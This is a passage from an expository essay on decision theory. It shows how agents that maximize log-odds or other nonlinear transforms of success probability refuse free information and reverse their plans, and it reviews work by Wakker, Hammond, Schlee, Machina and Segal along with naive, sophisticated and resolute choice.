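Looking raises the overall chance of success from 0.55% to 0.60%, as expected from the theorem that free information never hurts an expected-utility agent. But the log-odds agent refuses to look, because looking would lower its expected score by 0.21 nats. Learning the state lowers its score by 0.55 nats on average. Switching to the backup doubles its chance in the bad state, which adds 0.69 nats half of the time, or 0.35 nats on average, and so makes up for only part of the loss.

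The agent accepts only if the log-odds of its two possible chances after looking, 1% and the backup's b, average more than −5.20. So b must have log-odds above −5.80, which means a chance of at least about 0.30%. At that point, looking would raise the overall chance to 0.65%, so the agent can turn down a signal that would have brought almost ten extra successes in every 10,000 projects. When all the chances are this small, a quick test is whether the geometric mean of the two, √(1% × b), is greater than 0.55%. If it is, the agent looks.

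The backup does make learning the state more attractive, cutting the fall in score from 0.55 nats to 0.21. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Making Information More Valuable*, proves that a change to an expected-utility agent's decision problem makes every signal more valuable exactly when it adds a convex function to the agent's value function, which gives the best expected payoff at each possible belief. Such an agent's value function is already straight or convex, so information can't have a negative value. The log-odds agent starts with a concave value function, and a backup adds some convexity but perhaps not enough to offset this. Whitmeyer also finds that, when the agent's utility is transformed, greater risk aversion can either raise or lower the value of information. Because that transform applies to the payoff from each outcome before averaging, the value never falls below zero.

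A weaker test can be worthless to an agent that maximizes p and still make a log-odds agent worse off. With the 0.2% backup available, the project remains the better choice unless the probability of the good state falls below one in nine. A test that is right 80% of the time can lower that probability only to 20%, so an agent that maximizes p would neither gain nor lose from the test. De Lara and Gossner (2019) prove in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* that information is worthless to an expected-utility agent only in cases like this, where one action is best, or tied for best, whatever the result. The log-odds agent would still lose 0.14 nats by looking.

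When two actions are tied, even a weak signal can help an agent choose between them. De Lara and Gossner show that the signal's value is then roughly proportional to how far it moves the agent's beliefs. The objective's penalty for information grows with the square of that distance, so it matters less for weak signals than for strong ones. Replacing the backup with a plan that has a 0.85% chance of success in the good state and 0.25% in the bad one creates such a tie, because the plan's overall chance is 0.55%, the same as the project's.

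| Signal | Chance after "good" | Chance after "bad" | Overall chance | Score (mean log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.55% | −5.20 |
| Test that is right 60% of the time | 0.64% | 0.49% | 0.565% | −5.18 |
| Perfect test | 1% | 0.25% | 0.625% | −5.29 |

The log-odds agent accepts the unreliable test and refuses the perfect one, although the perfect test would raise its chance of success by five times as much. Blackwell's result implies that an expected-utility agent could never prefer the less reliable test.

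### Paying for news that can't help

Replacing p with 1−p reverses the sign of the log-odds, so every example of aversion to information near 0% has a matching example of attraction to it near 100%. Suppose a project has a 99.9% chance of success in the good state and 99% in the bad one, with the states equally likely and no backup. The overall chance is 99.45%, which has log-odds of 5.20. After learning the state, the agent has log-odds of 6.91 or 4.60, which average 5.75. Learning the state therefore raises its expected log-odds by 0.55 nats, even though it can't use the information.

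The agent would even damage the project to get this news. Suppose a test reveals the state but multiplies the odds of failure by 1.7 in both states. The damage lowers the log-odds of success by 0.53 nats, slightly less than the agent gains from the news, so it runs the test. The chance of failure rises from 0.55% to 0.93%, which means about 38 more failures in every 10,000 projects.

This matters because some people use log-odds for safety. The LessWrong post *upper bounds on tolerable risk* expresses risk thresholds in base-10 log-odds, so that a 99.99% chance of safety scores about 4. This is convenient for stating a single threshold. But if a company paid engineers according to the average of such scores, they could gain about a quarter of a point by ordering an inspection like the one above, even if it made nothing safer. Using log-probability would remove this incentive, because near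 99%, learning the state would slightly lower the average score, by 0.00001 nats.

Between the two extremes, whether a signal raises or lowers the expected score depends on the signal's shape as well as the current chance of success. Chen shows this with a general transform that is concave, then convex. One such transform, arcsin√p, is finite at p = 0 and p = 1, so it can give finite scores to signals that fully reveal the outcome.

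| Current chance | Possible chances after signal | Score without signal | Average score with signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% or 100% | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 75% | 0% or 100% | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| 50% | 33% or 100% | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0% or 67% | 0.79 | 0.72 |

The agent refuses to learn the result when its chance of success is 25%, but wants to learn it at 75%. At 50%, it accepts a signal that can prove success but not failure, and refuses one that can prove failure but not success. These two signals are mirror images and spread the chance of success equally widely.

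Log-odds produce the same pattern when the starting chance is 50%. A signal that moves the chance to 90% one time in five and to 40% otherwise raises mean log-odds by 0.12 nats. A signal that moves it to 10% one time in five and to 60% otherwise lowers mean log-odds by the same amount. A signal that is equally likely to move the chance to 1% or 99% leaves mean log-odds at zero, but it lowers mean log-probability by 1.61 nats.

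### Why the objective needs a scoring date

Eventually everyone finds out whether the project succeeded, and the chance of success becomes 100% or 0%. Under log-probability, success then scores 0 and failure scores minus infinity, so the average is minus infinity for any project that could fail. In the KL formula, failure has zero probability given success, which makes the divergence infinite. An agent that averages over final results therefore can't rank two projects unless one is certain to succeed.

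The average log-odds is undefined, as it was when the list of states settled whether the project succeeds. No convention about infinity can sensibly fix this. A test that might prove success but could never prove failure would give an average of plus infinity, even for a project with a 0.55% chance of success, and one that might prove failure but could never prove success would give minus infinity.

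Small errors in the report of the final result make the average finite but leave it very sensitive to the error rate. Suppose the report is wrong with the same probability, e, whether the project succeeds or fails. The report then changes mean log-odds by

(2p − 1)(1 − 2e) ln[(1 − e)/e]

For p = 0.55%, the charge is 1.7 nats if the report is wrong 10% of the time, 4.5 nats at 1% and 6.8 nats at 0.1%. Each further tenfold cut in the error rate adds about 2.3 nats. At p = 50%, the charge is zero whatever the error rate.

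The objective must therefore set a time, before the final result, at which f applies. For example, it might use the log-odds of a successful launch as the team judges them at noon on launch day. Only news that arrives before noon then affects the average score. An agent that refused to learn the state at 11:59 could learn it at 12:01 without lowering its average score, although by then it might be too late to switch to the backup. If scoring happens at the moment of choice, no news can arrive between the choice and the scoring, and the objective becomes reading A.

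Transforms that are finite at 0% and 100% still work once the final result is known, but the average score depends on when the probability is assessed. With pass@8 as the transform, a 10% chance scores 0.57 before the result. Afterwards the score is either 1 or 0, and it averages 0.10.

### The logarithmic scoring rule rewards information

The logarithmic scoring rule also uses the logarithm of a probability, but it rewards people for finding things out. A forecaster states a probability q that an event will happen. The score is ln q if it happens and ln(1−q) if it doesn't. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) credits the rule to I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1952.

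A forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports it honestly expects to score

p ln p + (1−p) ln(1−p)

This function is convex, equal to zero at 0% and 100% and lowest at 50%. A scoring rule is proper if no other report has a higher expected score than an honest one. Gneiting and Raftery prove that under any proper scoring rule, the expected score from honest reports is a convex function of the forecaster's belief. So free information never lowers an honest forecaster's expected score under such a rule.

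(Some authors use the opposite sign. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most of the more recent literature treats lower scores as better. With that convention, the expected score is concave and the forecaster tries to minimize it.)

The two averages move in opposite directions in the running example.

| What is known | Average logarithmic score | Average ln p |
|---|---|---|
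| Overall chance only | −0.034 | −5.20 |
| State | −0.032 | −5.76 |
| Final result | 0 | −∞ |

The forecaster gains about 0.002 nats by learning the state. The general formula for this gain is

p × KL(P(X | success)‖P(X)) + (1−p) × KL(P(X | failure)‖P(X))

Both terms have a plus sign, so the gain is never negative. The difference from maximizing ln p arises when the project fails. A forecaster who correctly says that failure is almost certain gets nearly the highest possible score, while an agent that maximizes ln p gets a very low score for the same belief, however accurate it is.

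The scoring rule would still be a bad objective for someone who can influence the result. When the chance of success is below 50%, an honest forecaster's expected score rises as success becomes less likely. It is −0.056 for a project with a 1% chance of success and −0.008 for one with a 0.1% chance. A manager who wanted only to maximize this score would choose the project with the 0.1% chance.

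## Testing whether plans survive the arrival of news

An agent can accept a free report, plan for everything it might contain, and still not do what it planned. Such an agent is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that it prefers one plan in advance and a different action when the time comes, though nothing unexpected has happened. Reading C, on which the agent weighs f(p) against costs, produces this inconsistency with ordinary numbers.

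### A plan that reverses

The running project has a 1% chance of success in the good state and a 0.1% chance in the bad one. The agent maximizes the log-odds of its overall chance, given what it knows, minus its expected cost in nats. A free report will reveal the state. If the state is bad, the agent can then raise its chance from 0.1% to 0.2% at a cost of 0.4 nats.

| When the agent decides | Chance if it won't pay | Chance if it will | Gain in log-odds | Expected cost | Choice |
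|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 0.55% | 0.60% | 0.09 | 0.2 | Don't pay |
| After a "bad" report | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.69 | 0.4 | Pay |

The agent knows from the start that a bad report is as likely as a good one and decides not to pay if the report is bad, but it pays when a bad report arrives.

An agent that foresees this has a reason not to look at the report. If it looks, it will pay in the bad state, which it values today at −5.11 − 0.20 = −5.31. If it doesn't look, it scores −5.20. The proof that free information never hurts assumes the agent can look and then ignore the result, but this agent can't trust itself to do that. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) accordingly lists dynamic consistency among the theorem's conditions and credits Skyrms with identifying its role.

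Here the agent loses nothing by refusing the report, because the report had no use that the agent approved of in advance. That changes if knowing the state also allows a free adjustment that raises the chance in the good state from 1% to 1.1%. Looking, adjusting and not paying would score −5.11. But the agent expects that if it looked it would also pay, which would score −5.23. Not looking scores −5.20, so it doesn't look. It turns down a free report that would have raised its chance of success from 0.55% to 0.65%.

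The plan reverses because of the slope of the log-odds, 1/(p(1−p)). Judged by this slope, an extra percentage point is worth about 1.8 nats at an overall chance of 0.55%, about 10 nats at 0.1%, and about 1 nat at 1%. The payment gives up 4 nats per percentage point gained, which is more than the gain is worth before the report but less than it is worth after a bad one. Allowing for the size of the step, the plan reverses for any payment between about 0.18 and 0.69 nats.

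A good report can cause the opposite reversal. Suppose the adjustment in the good state costs 0.13 nats. Before the report, it adds 0.09 nats at an expected cost of 0.065, so the agent plans to buy it. Once the agent knows that the state is good, the adjustment adds 0.096 nats at a cost of 0.13, so the agent decides not to buy it.

We can test any objective of the form f(p) minus cost by comparing the slope of f at the present chance with its slope at each chance the news could produce. If any of those slopes differs from the present one, a small improvement whose cost per unit of probability lies between the two will produce a reversal. Only a straight line has the same slope everywhere, so the only f that passes at every cost is p multiplied by the value of a success.

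The position of f matters here too. Suppose the agent took the log-odds in each state and then averaged them. Judged before the news, the plan to pay would gain 0.35 nats for an expected cost of 0.2. Judged afterwards, it would gain 0.69 nats for a cost of 0.4. The agent would favour paying at both points, so its plans would be consistent, although it could still dislike information for the reasons in the previous section.

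Investors know the problem from objectives that reward a high average return and penalize its variance. He and Zhou (2021), in *Who Are I*, describe a general form of objective that adds a function G of an expected outcome to ordinary expected values. If G is nonlinear, the plan that is best today may no longer be best tomorrow. Log-odds minus cost fits this form, since the overall chance of success is the expected value of a variable that equals 1 for success and 0 for failure.

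### Wakker's tree

Wakker (1988) showed in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* that every violation of independence leads to a case like this one. In the running example, Save gives a 0.1% chance of success with no payment, Spend gives a 0.2% chance with a payment of 0.4, and Lucky gives a 1% chance with no payment. The agent prefers Spend to Save, but it prefers a coin toss between Save and Lucky to a coin toss between Spend and Lucky, which violates independence. This violation requires more than two outcomes, and the payment creates four (success or failure, each with or without paying).

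Now suppose a single coin flip decides whether the agent gets Lucky, and the agent can learn the result before choosing between Save and Spend.

1. If the agent declines the offer, it has to choose between the two coin tosses, and it takes Save-or-Lucky.
2. If it accepts and the coin gives Lucky, there is nothing left to choose.
3. If it accepts and the coin doesn't give Lucky, the agent faces Save and Spend directly, and it takes Spend.
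4. Accepting therefore amounts to choosing Spend-or-Lucky. The agent likes that less than Save-or-Lucky, so it declines.

These steps apply to any agent that violates independence, not only to one that maximizes log-odds, because every violation involves three gambles and a mixing probability that can be used in the same way. The Allais choices are one such violation. Wakker's result, the converse of Good's theorem, is that an agent that never refuses free information must satisfy independence.

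The argument assumes that the agent can compare all gambles, ranks them without cycles and multiplies out their probabilities. Wakker also requires that the report change the agent's beliefs only through its content and change nothing else, including what the agent wants. The agent also can't enjoy or dislike analysing the choice, because a report leaves fewer cases to think through and someone might want it for that reason.

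The most important assumption concerns step 3, where the agent takes whatever it then prefers. A referee objected that this tacitly assumes dynamic consistency, which would ruin the argument because dynamic consistency is more or less equivalent to independence. Wakker answered that the agent only has to foresee its later choice, not approve of it in advance, and that it cannot bind itself to a different one. He granted that a critic could still call the reasoning circular, because anyone defending a violation can say that the report changed something else. On that view, he wrote, the paper is more a proposal about what the basic terms of decision theory should mean than a proof.

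### Replies to Wakker

The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on “Nonexpected utility as aversion of information”*, pointed out that the tree needs one coin that settles both gambles, Save-or-Lucky and Spend-or-Lucky. Suppose instead that each gamble has its own coin. An agent that sees both coins can take Lucky whenever either offers it, which happens three times in four, and is left with Spend otherwise. In the running example, its overall chance becomes 0.8% for an expected cost of 0.1, and its score rises from −5.20 to −4.92, so it chooses to look. An agent that violates independence would refuse some free report, but not necessarily every one. Wakker replied that he had meant to claim only that it would refuse some.

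Sobel also doubted that the refusal settles anything about rationality. In his view, the agent declines for reasons it could consider fully rational, given the attitude to risk that produced the violation. Anyone who finds that attitude reasonable should closely examine the supposed proofs that declining free information never is. This seems logically right, because Wakker's tree links the judgment that the attitude is reasonable to the judgment that declining free information can be, and a reader can accept both or reject both. The argument is less help to someone who has adopted log-odds minus cost for convenience, because that person has no attitude to risk to defend and only wants the project to succeed at a sensible cost.

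The economist David Kelsey raised a more personal case in the same set of commentaries. Someone may carry a gene that will kill them at about 40, and may decline a test because they don't want to live with the knowledge. Wakker answered that if the result affected no later action or feeling, the person should be indifferent to the test. He suspected that Kelsey's example implicitly included such feelings. Kelsey also noted that an expected-utility agent gains nothing from the report in Wakker's tree, because it would make the same choice either way. That agent is therefore indifferent to the report, while the non-expected-utility agent refuses it.

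Irving LaValle, who worked on decision trees, thought the argument valid and saw a further practical problem. Analysts usually cut a tree off at a convenient point and assign a single value to whatever follows. Without independence, the part they cut off can change the ranking of today's options. To be confident of its first move, an agent would need a tree that included everything it cares about in the future.

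The example has a version of this problem, because whether the agent plans to pay in the bad state depends on how well things would have gone in the good one. Suppose the good state also offered only a 0.1% chance of success. Planning to pay in the bad state would then raise the overall chance from 0.1% to 0.15%, a gain of 0.41 nats for an expected cost of 0.2, so the agent would plan to pay.

### Perfect information and Schlee's result

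From Wakker's report, the agent learns the state but not whether the project will succeed. Schlee (1991), in *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory*, studied perfect information, which settles everything that bears on the outcome. He kept Wakker's forward-looking agent and proved that it never refuses perfect information if and only if it respects a weak form of dominance. If two gambles have the same list of probabilities, and one has a prize at least as good as the other's at every place on the list, this form of dominance requires the agent to rate that gamble at least as highly.

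Without the report, the agent has to use the same action in every case. The report lets it choose the best action for each case, so its prize is always at least as good as it would have been otherwise. By dominance, the resulting gamble is at least as good overall. Conversely, if an agent prefers a dominated gamble to the one that dominates it, we can build a choice between two actions in which a perfect report would leave the agent with the gamble it ranks lower.

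The earlier example of separately squared probabilities illustrates the second half. That agent scores a certain $100 at 100 and an even chance of $100 or $101 at 50.25. Suppose one action pays $100 whatever a coin does, and another pays $100 on heads and $101 on tails. If the agent sees the coin first, it will collect the extra dollar on tails, which gives it the gamble it scores at 50.25, so it would rather not see the coin. An agent that follows Quiggin's rule would look, because that rule respects dominance.

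Schlee's result has limited use for rescaled success chances. On reading B, the agent can violate it badly. Suppose the transform is pass@8 and there are two methods that never both work, each with a 10% chance of success. A perfect report would reveal which method will work, if either will, and so raise the chance of success from 10% to 20%. An agent that averages its transformed chance over the report's possible results scores 0.57 without the report and only 0.20 with it, so it refuses the report even though it always prefers success to failure.

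The reason is that an agent on reading B breaks two of Schlee's other assumptions. One is that the agent judges a gamble only by the final prizes and their overall probabilities. The other is that a prize is worth the same whatever gamble it came from. The agent breaks them because it values beliefs rather than final outcomes, so dominance among final outcomes doesn't protect it. For example, a report that replaces a 10% chance with certainty takes away something the agent valued at 0.57.

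Reading C isn't safe either, because log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%. This puts log-odds minus cost outside Schlee's framework, and the agent can refuse even a perfect report. Suppose the payment in the bad state costs 200 nats and turns one failure in a thousand into a success. An agent that knew it was facing that one case would make the payment at any finite cost. Before the agent knows, the payment adds 0.09 nats to its log-odds for an expected cost of 0.1 nats, so it would rather not find out.

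### Hammond's argument

Wakker's agent gives up information. The economist Peter Hammond argued that an agent that violates independence goes wrong before it does that, in how it behaves in a decision tree. *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (Hammond, 1988) starts from a rule that specifies the acceptable options at every choice point of every tree. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Grilo, 2026) summarizes the argument's premises in plain language, and Hammond approved the summary. The main premises are as follows.

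1. If two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behavior leads to the same consequences in both, however differently the trees branch.
2. At any choice point, the agent does what it would do if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
3. The rule covers every finite tree.

Together, these premises imply that the agent ranks all gambles, without cycles, and satisfies independence. If its acceptable choices also vary continuously with the probabilities, it maximizes expected utility.

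Hammond used "consequentialism" for the first premise, but later writers mostly use it for the second. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, gives a version of the theorem that is easier to apply. Suppose an agent multiplies out probabilities and looks only forward when it chooses. Then it will always carry out the plan it preferred in advance if and only if it satisfies independence.

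The plan-reversal example shows why. An agent that looks only forward pays whenever it finds itself in the bad state. To keep its plans, it must therefore prefer in advance the plan to pay if the state is bad. Multiplying out the probabilities gives that plan a 0.60% chance of success at an expected cost of 0.2, and the alternative a 0.55% chance at no cost. Log-odds minus cost ranks the alternative higher, so the agent must give up looking only forward, keeping its plans, or multiplying out the probabilities.

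The theorem concerns behavior in every possible decision tree, so an agent that never receives news between planning and acting could violate independence without ever breaking a plan. The theorem's complete ranking follows almost directly from the requirement that at least one option always be acceptable under the rule. In a discussion under Grilo's summary, Anthony DiGiovanni objected that this shows only how we can represent an agent's behavior, not that the agent must be able to compare all its options when it deliberates, and Grilo agreed.

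Nebout (2014) distinguishes two properties that are both called dynamic consistency. One is indifference to when uncertainty resolves, and the other is carrying out the strategy chosen at the start. They are equivalent under expected utility, but otherwise one can hold without the other, so an experiment that tests one may provide little evidence about the other.

### Four ways to choose when plans and later preferences conflict

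The economist Robert Strotz described the basic options in the 1950s, and others have added to them since. Etchart-Vincent illustrates them with Ulysses, whose ship is approaching the Sirens. A naive Ulysses sails in to listen, planning to leave later, and hits the rocks. A sophisticated Ulysses knows he wouldn't leave, so he stays away from the coast. A resolute Ulysses listens for a while and then leaves, as planned. In the original story, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast.

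The differences for an agent that maximizes log-odds minus cost are clearest in the version of the example with the free adjustment in the good state.

| Way of choosing | Sees the report? | Pays if state is bad? | Overall chance | Score in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Yes | Yes | 0.65% | −5.23 |
| Sophisticated | No | – | 0.55% | −5.20 |
| Resolute | Yes | No | 0.60% | −5.11 |
| Lets past risks count | Yes | No | 0.60% | −5.11 |

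An agent using **naive choice** makes the best plan from where it stands at each step and assumes that it will stick to that plan. It looks at the report because it expects to adjust and not pay, but after looking it pays.

A naive agent can do much worse than this. Suppose one plan is free and has a 0.1% chance of success, while another has a 1% chance and costs 2.31 nats. Log-odds minus cost scores both at −6.91. A fair coin toss between them has an overall success chance of 0.55% and an expected cost of 1.16 nats, which scores −6.35, so the agent prefers the toss to either plan. But once the coin has landed, the agent is back to a single plan that scores −6.91, and another toss looks better by 0.55 nats. Someone could charge it 0.5 nats per toss until its money ran out. Even if tossing were free, the agent would keep tossing and never start the project.

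Etchart-Vincent doubts that exploitation of this kind matters much for people, because competition between exploiters would push the charge towards zero and the victim would probably notice and stop. These are fair points about people, but a program may not notice unless its designer has arranged for it to.

**Sophisticated choice.** A sophisticated agent works backward from the end of the decision tree, predicts what it would do at each point, and picks the best plan among those it would actually carry out. In the example, it predicts that it would pay if it looked, so it doesn't look. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, proved that this behavior can be characterized using only the agent's advance preferences between whole decision trees, without the usual interpretation of a series of selves playing a game against each other. For instance, the agent in the example would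 prefer a tree without the option to pay.

With the adjustment available, a device that locked its money away would be worth up to 0.09 nats to it, the difference between −5.11 and −5.20. If it could not avoid the report, the lock would be worth up to 0.12 nats. People also pay for such constraints, as in the clubs for saving money and losing weight that Etchart-Vincent mentions.

Sophisticated agents don't always do better than naive ones. He and Zhou cite work in which, among people who give extra weight to immediate rewards, those who foresee their own lapses can act too early and end up worse off in the long run than those who don't. They conclude that no single standard ranks the types. The table supports this conclusion, since the naive agent has the highest chance of success. In the basic example, the extra chance is worth the added cost if a success is worth more than 400 nats of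 cost. An objective that included a fixed value for success would give the same answer before and after the report.

Hammond objects to both naive and sophisticated choice because the shape of the tree determines the agent's outcome. The agent ends up not paying if it must fix its policy before the report, but paying if it chooses afterward. This violates his first premise, since the same consequences were achievable in both cases.

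The philosopher Edward McClennen defended keeping to the plan, an approach called **resolute choice**. A resolute agent chooses the best plan in advance and follows it, even though it would rather do something else when the time comes. It looks at the report, makes the adjustment if the state is good, and doesn't pay if the state is bad. This is the best available result as judged when the plan is made.

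In the bad state, an agent that keeps to its plan passes up a gain of 0.29 nats, as measured by applying its objective afresh. McClennen argues for accepting this loss because the earlier and later selves can both expect to benefit from a general policy of cooperating. Etchart-Vincent finds this plausible but reports that the few available experiments suggest people mostly look forward and systematically depart from their plans. An agent can make it easier to keep to its plans by treating each lapse as a precedent that puts every later plan at risk. A designer has an easier option, which is to compute the policy once and not let the agent revise it.

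*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) uses resolute choice to explain why an agent might honor a contract after the other side has committed itself. Before the other side decides whether to accept, the agent plans either to comply or to exploit. If planning to exploit would lead the other side to refuse, the agent does better by planning to comply and then complying. But if the other side would accept anyway, and exploiting is at least as good for the agent, resolute choice no longer gives it a reason to comply fully, because planning to comply was no better to begin with.

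The same idea can rule out harm from information. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) studies agents that have a set of plausible probability distributions instead of one. Before seeing a signal, an agent chooses a whole policy for using it, and one option is to ignore the signal. Iskandar proves that perfect information never has negative value for an agent that ranks policies by their worst expected value.

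Hammond would object that a resolute agent breaks the second premise. It pays if it starts in the bad state with no history, but not if it reaches that state after making a plan, even though what lies ahead is the same in both cases.

**Letting past risks count.** The economist Mark Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejected that premise outright. He thought an agent whose preferences don't separate across states in advance has no reason to separate them later. In a passage quoted in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto, 1990), he described a risk that the agent ran but that didn't materialize as "gone in the sense of having been consumed", rather than irrelevant.

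His best-known example is a mother with one gift and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either one outright. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the gift, and asks for another toss. She refuses, because he has had his chance.

An agent that followed Machina would likewise stick with the result of its coin toss between the two plans, provided the coin had the odds it liked best. In the bad state, it would still count the chance of success it had had in the good one. So it would compare 0.55% with 0.60%, as it did in advance, and not pay. Unlike a resolute agent, it wouldn't be tempted to pay.

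This repair makes the agent's choices depend on its history, because it has to remember and use the earlier probabilities of states that it now knows are false. In the basic example, if the good state had started with a probability of 10% instead of 50%, paying in the bad state would gain 0.39 nats for an expected loss of 0.36, so the agent would pay. Two agents with the same options, knowledge and objective could then choose differently because one of them started with a higher probability for the good state. The designer also has to decide when the history begins, and it isn't obvious how.

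Hammond would answer that anything that should affect a decision, including regret or a sense of having had one's chance, belongs in the description of the consequences. If the mother cares about fairness, then "Abigail gets the gift after a fair toss" is a different consequence from "Abigail gets the gift". This answer works well for the mother but is much less convincing for the log-odds agent, whose lost 1% chance affected nobody. A designer who wrote that lost chance into the consequences would only be defending the formula.

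Gul and Lantto accepted Machina's criticism but asked which weaker tests a rational agent should still pass. One test is whether the agent can solve a decision tree by looking at each final choice separately. Suppose someone is equally happy with two plans for Monday: drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, or take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. They should then be equally happy to drive if it rains and walk if it is sunny. Gul and Lantto proved that, for agents that keep their plans and have continuous preferences that respect dominance, this condition is equivalent to a property they call betweenness. Betweenness means that an agent indifferent between two gambles is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. Log-odds minus cost fails even this weaker test, because the agent was indifferent between the two plans scored at −6.91 but would have given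 up 0.55 nats to toss a coin between them.

### Rescaling at one stage only

The remaining option is for the agent to stop multiplying probabilities across stages. It keeps its plans and looks only forward, but it values a two-stage gamble differently from the single gamble with the same overall chances. *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility* (Sarin and Wakker, 1998) shows how far such an agent can depart from expected utility if it must also use the same family of decision rules throughout. Under rules that transform probabilities, such as Quiggin's, it can depart in at most one stage. An agent that has a set of probability distributions and judges each option by the worst of them can meet all the conditions without that limit.

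Reading B with a single scoring date has this one-stage form. The agent transforms its chance of success at noon on launch day and takes ordinary averages over everything it might learn before then. This is why it chose to pay in the bad state both when planning in advance and after the news arrived. A designer can get both a transform and reliable plans by applying the transform at one date, but the agent will then charge for information, as the last section described. Models of saving and investment have a related limit. In *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) note that the standard models can't in general combine consistent plans, indifference to when risk resolves, and separate attitudes to time and risk.

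Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, denies that there is any conflict for agents with unknown probabilities. In his view, the usual argument tests plans against reports the theorist has chosen, when it should use the reports the agent expects. An agent that thinks it might learn something else, or nothing, isn't planning for the theorist's report. On his account, such an agent refuses information only when accepting it would compromise other information it expected to get. This defense doesn't apply to log-odds minus cost, because the agent in the example knows the probabilities, expects exactly the report it gets, and still reverses its plan.

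### Computing what such an agent will do

In recent mathematical work, researchers mostly take the inconsistency as given and study how a sophisticated agent would behave. They usually simplify long decision problems with Bellman's principle, that the remainder of a best plan is itself the best plan for the remaining problem. In *Variance strikes back*, Possamaï and Rossato (2025) study players whose objectives depend on a nonlinear function of an expected value, as in reading C. Bellman's principle fails for these players, so Possamaï and Rossato look instead for an equilibrium, which is a strategy that neither the other players nor a player's own later selves want to depart from.

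Being an equilibrium of this kind is a weaker requirement than being the best plan. In continuous time, the most common definition only requires that a brief departure brings no first-order gain, so an agent following an equilibrium strategy might still do better by departing from it. Stronger definitions exist, but in some problems no strategy meets the strongest of them.

Two papers from 2026 study this in settings closer to machine learning. *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* shows that repeatedly evaluating and improving a policy can reach an equilibrium when the objective includes a bonus for randomness. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* studies the same kind of bonus in problems with no end date. It contrasts its approach with earlier reinforcement learning algorithms for agents that discount the future unevenly, which mainly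 compute the plan that is best from the starting point.

So two systems with the same written objective can behave quite differently. A system that computes a policy at the start and then follows it is in effect resolute, while one that replans at every step is naive unless its planner predicts the later replanning. *Here, there and everywhere* (2026) works through an example in which the gap between the three kinds of behavior can be measured. Anyone judging an agent with a nonlinear objective therefore needs to know how often it replans as well as what it maximizes.

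Whoever uses such an agent may also need to decide what to show it. Suppose the owner of the running project values a success at 200 nats of cost. In the bad state, the payment costs 0.4 nats but adds only 0.2 nats of expected value for the owner. An agent that maximizes log-odds minus cost won't pay if it doesn't know the state, and the project is then worth 1.1 nats to the owner. If the owner shows it the report, it pays in the bad state, and the project's value falls to 1.0 nats.

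According to *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026), when someone else acts on the data by a fixed rule, more informative data can hurt exactly when the expected loss from following that rule is not a concave function of beliefs. Suppose the payment is due only if the state is bad. The agent then agrees to pay once it is about 88% sure of the bad state, and the owner's expected loss jumps at that point. A test that is right 80% of the time does no harm because it never makes the agent that sure. The owner would be better off giving this agent that test than one that is right 95% of the time, which can push the agent past 88%.

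## Testing whether the order in which uncertainties resolve matters

An agent on reading B violates reduction, so its choices can depend on which uncertainty the first stage of a lottery resolves. A test for this keeps the probabilities fixed and changes only the order in which the uncertainties resolve.

### One prospect in three orders

The running project involves two uncertainties, the state of the world and the result. An agent that accepts reduction multiplies out the probabilities and gets 0.55% whichever resolves first. An agent that rejects it applies f to the chance of success after each possible outcome of the first stage, then averages the results.

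The table uses the transform arcsin√p, which, unlike log-odds, is finite at 0% and 100%. The alternative to the project gives a 0.5% chance of success in either state.

| Order | Project's score | Flat chance's score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| State first, result later | 0.0659 | 0.0708 | Flat chance |
| Result first | 0.0086 | 0.0079 | Project |
| Both at once, in the second stage | 0.0742 | 0.0708 | Project |

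If the first stage settles the result, either alone or together with the state, the chance of success after that stage is either 100% or 0%. The score is p × f(1) + (1−p) × f(0), which is linear in p, so the agent ranks options by their plain chance of success whatever f is. If both uncertainties resolve in the second stage, the score is f of the overall chance, which is reading A and gives the same ranking. Only the state-first order can change the choice, and here it does so for any flat chance between 0.43% and 0.55%.

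The damage is much larger if the two options resolve in different orders. A project with a 0.01% chance of success scores 0.0100 if its result arrives in the second stage, while the running project with an early result scores only 0.0086. The agent would therefore accept one fifty-fifth of the chance of success to find out later.

### Segal's recursive method

Economists first encountered this problem in gambles for money. Segal (1990), in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, studied lotteries whose prizes are tickets for other lotteries. He distinguished the reduction axiom from compound independence, which says that the agent always prefers the whole lottery after one of its tickets is replaced with a ticket the agent likes better. Together with continuity, the two axioms imply expected utility. Either axiom alone is compatible with any ranking of ordinary one-stage gambles.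 Segal judged that people seem to satisfy compound independence but not always reduction.

If we drop reduction, we are left with a recursive method, which works backward from the last stage. Suppose a fair coin decides whether someone gets a ticket with an 80% chance of $100 or one with a 40% chance. The person follows Quiggin's rule with w(p) = p² and counts utility in dollars.

1. The 80% ticket is worth 0.64 × $100 = $64. This is its certainty equivalent, the sure sum that the person likes exactly as much.
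2. The 40% ticket is worth 0.16 × $100 = $16.
3. The coin toss is now an even chance of $64 or $16. Quiggin's rule gives the better prize a weight of 0.25 and the worse one 0.75, so the toss is worth $28.

Multiplying out the probabilities instead gives a 60% chance of $100, worth $36. The person values the same chance of the same money $8 less when the uncertainty resolves in two steps.

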